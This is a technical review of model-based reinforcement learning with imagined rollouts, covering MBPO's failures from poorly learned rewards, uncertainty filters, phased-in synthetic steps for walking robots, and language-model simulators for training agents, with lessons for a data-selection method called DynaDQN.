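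If nearly exact rewards help and the networks' predictions hurt, the reward model is the cause, as Jha and colleagues suspect. If nearly exact rewards also hurt, the cause is how the DQN uses imagined steps, for example how much they displace real ones. If Double DQN closes most of the gap between learning with and without the networks, the maximum is an important cause. If the gap keeps changing sign between seeds and averages about zero, the original result was probably due to chance.

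Starting the imagined steps after 5, 50 or 200 episodes would show how much the shortage of early measurements matters. The researcher should also train the target model on a sample of the chosen sets, to check whether a higher measured reward leads to higher accuracy. A problem with 16 clusters is easier for the reward model than one with 64, so DynaDQN could still fail on the larger problem even if it does well on the smaller one.

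A much simpler check needs no extra proxy runs. DynaDQN measures a real reward at every step, so it could record the networks' prediction just before each measurement and compare the two. The networks haven't yet trained on that reward, so the comparison would be a fair test of their accuracy on the selections the policy visits. It would also show whether the networks are more accurate when they agree, as the disagreement test assumes.

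*Model-based reinforcement learning for biological sequence design*, by Dohan, Colwell and colleagues, introduces DyNA-PPO, a method for designing DNA and protein sequences that uses a model only if it is accurate enough. For each new round of laboratory measurements, DyNA-PPO trains its policy on a simulator fitted to earlier measurements. According to *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022), a model joins the simulator's ensemble only if it passes five-fold cross-validation, in which it predicts each fifth of the data after training on the rest. The recommended minimum is an R² of 0.5.

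DynaDQN could use the same rule and fall back on ordinary DQN whenever no network passes. It would have to calculate R² separately for the first, second, third and fourth additions, since a network that has learned only that the first reward is large could otherwise pass easily.

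## Synthetic rollouts in control tasks and language agents

DynaDQN is one small test of synthetic rollouts. Researchers have tested them much more thoroughly in control tasks, where a program learns to move a robot, usually a simulated one. They have found clear successes and failures, and traced one failure to rewards the model had learned badly. Control is harder than data selection in one respect, because the learned model must also predict how the robot will move.

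### Short rollouts from real states

Many methods in this field are based on model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). To keep errors in predicted states from building up, MBPO starts every imagined rollout from a real state in the replay buffer and runs it for only a few steps, sometimes just one.

An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict both the next state and the reward, and the program picks one network at random for each imagined step. Soft actor-critic (SAC) then trains the policy. Like PPO, SAC has an actor and a critic, but its critic estimates the value of each action. SAC trained only on real steps is the natural baseline.

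Janner and colleagues also worked out when longer imagined rollouts are worthwhile. Let k be the number of imagined steps, ε_π how far the policy has moved since it collected the real data, and ε_m the model's error under the new policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Their limit on the gap between imagined and real returns simplifies to a multiple of

$$\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}$$

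The first term shrinks as k grows, because imagined steps follow the new policy while the stored real steps followed older ones. The second term grows because model errors build up. One more step lowers the total as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more. The model must therefore be accurate under a policy that did not generate its training data. In the paper's experiments, models trained on more real data lost less accuracy as the policy changed.

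Imagined steps usually outnumber real ones in the training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a typical ratio of 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one, and a common MBPO setting is 19 to 1.

### The same method on a second benchmark

MBPO became known for its results on OpenAI Gym, a standard set of tasks that includes making simulated figures walk and hop. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) also tested it on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine.

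On six Gym tasks, MBPO consistently outperformed SAC. With the same settings, it did no better than an untrained policy on seven of the 15 DeepMind tasks, according to the researchers' follow-up paper. SAC made progress on those seven. On the other eight, MBPO learned either more slowly than SAC or about as fast. A second Dyna-style method, ALM, also failed on six of the DeepMind tasks but learned them when the researchers removed its imagined steps.

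Since MBPO is SAC with imagined steps added, those steps must have caused the failures. On two tasks where MBPO failed, more imagined data led to worse policies. On one of them, which requires a humanoid figure to stand up, even a small share of imagined data made the policy much worse. The researchers also tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs and found none that worked reliably.

A further test replaced the learned model with the physics simulator itself, so every imagined step was exact. MBPO then improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but still learned no faster than SAC on four of the six tasks tested. Prediction errors therefore explain much of the failure, but not all of it. Another cause is that heavily trained networks can lose some of their ability to learn. Periodically resetting the actor and critic helped MBPO on some tasks, but it also helped SAC, which stayed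 ahead on most of them.

### A model that did not learn the reward

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, looked for the cause in the learned model. In an ordinary run, a bad policy collects poor data, which makes the model worse, so cause and effect are hard to separate. They therefore trained the model on recorded experience from a successful SAC policy, giving it the data gradually. On the humanoid standing task, many recorded rewards were well above zero, but the model predicted rewards close to zero.

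They attribute this to the difference in scale between rewards and state changes. MBPO's networks predict the change in the robot's state and the reward together, and a single loss adds up the errors. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, while some state variables can change by much more. Suppose there are 20 state variables whose changes have a standard deviation of 5, and the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3. The reward then contributes 0.09 of a total variance of 500.09, or about 0.02%, so a network can predict it poorly with almost no increase in total squared error. Dividing each output by its own standard deviation raises the reward's share to 1/21, or about 5%. This example exaggerates the problem, because MBPO's loss also adjusts for a variance that the network learns for each output.

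The bad rewards then distort the critic. Suppose a policy earns a true reward of 0.8 at every step. With a discount of 0.99, its true value is 0.8/0.01 = 80. If 95% of the critic's training steps have an imagined reward of zero for the same actions, the average reward is 0.04 and the critic learns a value of 4. If the imagined rewards are −0.05 instead, it learns a value of −0.75. With imagined rewards of zero, the differences between good and bad actions shrink to a twentieth of their true size, so the actor has little to learn from.

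In some runs, the estimated values fell to around −10⁸. Rewards near zero can't produce values that low by themselves, so the critic must also have extrapolated badly.

The first repair normalized each state variable and the reward separately. This brought the error in predicted rewards close to zero on the recorded data. In full training runs, the critic's estimates rose and the policy improved, though it still did worse than SAC. This is nearly a direct test of how reward accuracy affects training, but normalization also changes how the network learns the states.

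The second repair was to have the networks predict the next state instead of the change from the current state. On the humanoid standing task, the networks had predicted much more uncertainty about each step's outcome than on a Gym walking task, and predicting the next state sharply reduced that uncertainty. Part of the reduction may come from a change of scale if the researchers compared variances in normalized units, because a state usually varies more than its change in one step does. The policies' returns are therefore better evidence that the repair works than the drop in uncertainty is.

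The researchers tried all four combinations on the seven failing tasks, with three seeds each:

| What the model predicts | Separate normalization | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state | No | No better than random |
| Change in state | Yes | Modest improvement, low returns |
| Next state | No | Close to random |
| Next state | Yes | Strong returns on five of seven tasks |

Accurate rewards were therefore not enough while predicted states remained unreliable. With both repairs, MBPO beat SAC on three humanoid tasks and two four-legged robot tasks, and kept its strong results on Gym. It still failed on the two hopping tasks, but removing a contact sensor, whose readings jump suddenly, let it match SAC on one of them.

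A repaired model beat SAC on five of seven tasks, even though an exact model had failed to beat it on four of six. This is puzzling, but the difference between the two sets of tasks may partly explain it.

### Why uncertainty filters did not prevent the failure

Several descendants of MBPO try to discard imagined steps that are likely to be wrong. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two of them on the humanoid standing task. M2AC generates ten imagined steps at a time, keeps the five on which the networks agree most, and lowers their rewards slightly in proportion to the remaining disagreement. MACURA, from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), sets a limit on disagreement and can reject every step in a batch. With the original model, neither method did better than a random policy, but both recovered after the two repairs.

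All the networks had the same mismatch of scales, so they could all predict a reward near zero. M2AC keeps half of the imagined steps, even if all of them are bad. Its penalty also lowers the reward, which adds to the error when the prediction is already too low.

In the researchers' implementation, MACURA measured disagreement only about the next state. The limit on disagreement was also loose. In each round, the program took the 95th percentile of disagreement among imagined steps, averaged it over the rounds, and multiplied the average by five. Unless disagreement rose quickly during training, at least 95% of steps would pass.

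The researchers did not tune either filter exhaustively, so stricter settings might have worked better. The test also covers only one task, but it shows that a disagreement filter like DynaDQN's can fail completely.

### Where imagined steps help in control

Filtering can work well when the main problem is error that builds up from one state to the next. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) separate real randomness in the robot's movement from uncertainty due to scarce data, which appears as disagreement between the networks' average predictions. MBPO picks a network at random for each step, which adds this disagreement to the rollout as if it were real randomness. Their method, Infoprop, estimates the effect of the disagreement and removes it. It also tracks the total information lost to model error, and stops the rollout when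 the loss in one step or the total exceeds a limit.

On a standard hopping benchmark, Infoprop's imagined rollouts could run for up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO, and their states stayed closer to those of real rollouts. Across several tasks, Infoprop learned from fewer real steps than MBPO and reached better final performance. It also beat SAC with a fraction of the real steps. On a humanoid task, however, learning was unstable, and Frauenknecht and colleagues think this is mainly because the critic overfits. Better imagined data didn't fix the instability, which is consistent with the earlier test with an exact model.

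Infoprop treats the reward function as known and assumes that the model's next-state predictions are unbiased wherever Infoprop uses them. It therefore does not address the kind of reward error that harmed MBPO.

In *Learning to Walk With Less*, Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots to walk with PPO. Their learned model did have to predict the reward. Each rollout had 16 steps, and the model generated up to the last four in place of the physics simulator. The next rollout resumed from the last state the simulator had computed, so errors could not carry over. The table gives the highest reward reached, averaged over three runs.

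| Steps in each rollout | Go1 | Go2 | ANYmal-C | ANYmal-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from the simulator | 12.96 | 25.07 | 10.75 | 6.85 |
| 16 from the simulator | 33.27 | 33.01 | 18.31 | 12.61 |
| 14 from the simulator, 2 imagined | 33.42 | 34.51 | 19.35 | 12.64 |
| 12 from the simulator, 4 imagined from the start | 9.17 | 33.12 | 11.12 | 7.30 |
| 12 from the simulator, 4 imagined, phased in | 33.35 | 34.88 | 16.80 | 11.61 |

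On the Go1, which the researchers used to tune the method, using four imagined steps from the start gave a worse result than leaving them out, but phasing them in over the first 100 of 500 training iterations matched the result with 16 simulator steps. Affonso and colleagues attribute the worse result to the inaccurate early model, whose predictions spoiled the training data. Two imagined steps did no harm even from the start, and on all four robots they at least matched the full simulation. With four phased-in steps, the two ANYmal robots fell slightly short of the full simulation, although the ANYmal-D results varied too much between runs to establish a difference.

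The phased-in version reached a set level of performance on the Go1 after 19.64 million simulator steps instead of 27.53 million, or 29% fewer. Total training time fell by only 12%. An imagined step took 2 milliseconds and a simulator step took 31, but training the networks took the same time either way.

Abdelsalam, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025), in *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics*, took a different precaution. Their program learned equations for the motion of a two-rotor laboratory device, then calculated rewards from a formula they had written. During training, they tracked the gap between rewards under the learned equations and rewards in the real environment. The gap was large at first and shrank as the program collected more data. The method calls for using the equations to generate synthetic experience only once the gap is small.

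With imagined rollouts, the program needed 2,500 training episodes to follow a moving target, while the version without them needed about 4,500 and still oscillated more. In a simpler test, versions with imagined rollouts reached nearly the same final reward as those without, but sooner.

### Language models that simulate an agent's environment

A language agent is a language model that acts step by step, for example by clicking through a website to buy a product. Real websites can be slow to run and hard to reset, so researchers have started training agents in environments that another language model simulates. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) does this for software tools without access to the test environment.

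Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called DreamGym in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. Its eight-billion-parameter language model was trained on recorded sessions to predict what an agent would see after each action and whether the agent had completed the task. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end of a session if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so one wrong prediction about completion changes the session's only reward.

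The agents were tested on online shopping (WebShop), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and realistic websites (WebArena). The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three agent models and two training algorithms.

| Reinforcement learning | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 6.4 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
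| DreamGym, then real | 5,000 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 12.2 |

Chen and colleagues say simulated training is on par with real training on WebShop and ALFWorld. That is about right for WebShop, but on ALFWorld simulated training did worse in all six comparisons, by 5.6 points on average. Adding 5,000 real steps closed that gap. On WebArena, DreamGym did better in all six comparisons, though the paper's text gives success rates above 30% while its table has none above 14.5%. The baseline trained on real WebArena was weak. The researchers could run only four sessions at once, and the benchmark sometimes scored results wrongly, so even the real rewards contained errors.

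The count of zero real steps also excludes the data used to train the simulator. For WebShop, that data included 3,600 recorded sessions, or roughly 36,000 steps at the paper's estimate of ten steps per session.

Weakening the simulator lowered the agents' success rates. Removing its written reasoning before each prediction reduced success from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. Removing its access to similar past experience instead reduced success to 59.2% on WebShop and 9.7% on WebArena. Both changes affect predicted pages and predicted rewards together. The paper's theory treats page errors and reward errors separately, but its experiments never vary reward error alone.

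A simulator that deliberately departs from the real environment can train agents better than an accurate copy. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), disturbing the simulation to expose agents' weaknesses improved scores by 12.3 points on one benchmark and 16.3 on another, far more than ordinary simulation did. Agents trained this way reached 50.3% on search tasks, better than agents trained with a live search engine. However, without a detailed description of the starting situation, the simulator was less accurate and the agents improved less.

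Unusual situations can teach an agent something new as long as the rewards still identify good actions. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark of how accurately language models simulate environments, warns that agents may otherwise learn from corrupted rewards.

The closest parallel to a learned reward for training data is *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026). Its agents write solutions to research tasks, and a language model predicts the score that each solution would get if someone ran it. The agent learns from each predicted score minus the average for its group of attempts:

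$$\hat A_i = \hat r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \hat r_j$$

An error common to the whole group cancels out, as it does when ranking subsets. Suppose two solutions would really score 70 and 76. Predictions of 80 and 86 give exactly the right learning signal, but predictions of 76 and 74 reverse it, even though their average error is smaller. The paper acknowledges that predicted and real outcomes can differ. The predictor also starts from the same language model as the agent, so the two may share blind spots.

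### What carries over to data selection

Short rollouts and Infoprop's stopping rule mainly address errors in predicted states, which don't arise in cluster selection. Failures caused by wrong states and successes from better state predictions are therefore both weak evidence about whether synthetic rollouts work for data selection.

The mismatch between state and reward scales can't occur in DynaDQN either, because its networks predict only rewards. But the large reward for the first addition could cause a similar imbalance. A developer could normalize the rewards separately for the first, second, third and fourth additions, train the networks on the normalized values, and convert the predictions back before the DQN uses them. This would give the small differences between later additions more weight in training.

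Reward models also have much less to learn from in data selection. In Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's experiments, the warm-up alone took 10,000 real steps, at least five times as many as the cluster study's DQN takes in a whole run. Proxy measurements are also noisier than a simulated robot's rewards. An inaccurate reward model is therefore a bigger risk in data selection, even though it has less to predict.

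The potential saving is larger in cluster selection, however, because a 5-second measurement probably takes up most of each step. Avoiding 29% of the measurements could therefore save nearly 29% of the time, compared with the 12% saved with the walking robots.

The experiments with walking robots and language agents also suggest a different training schedule for DynaDQN. DynaDQN could phase in the imagined steps once its networks are accurate enough, then finish with measured rewards only, to give the policy a chance to unlearn errors from its imagined experience.
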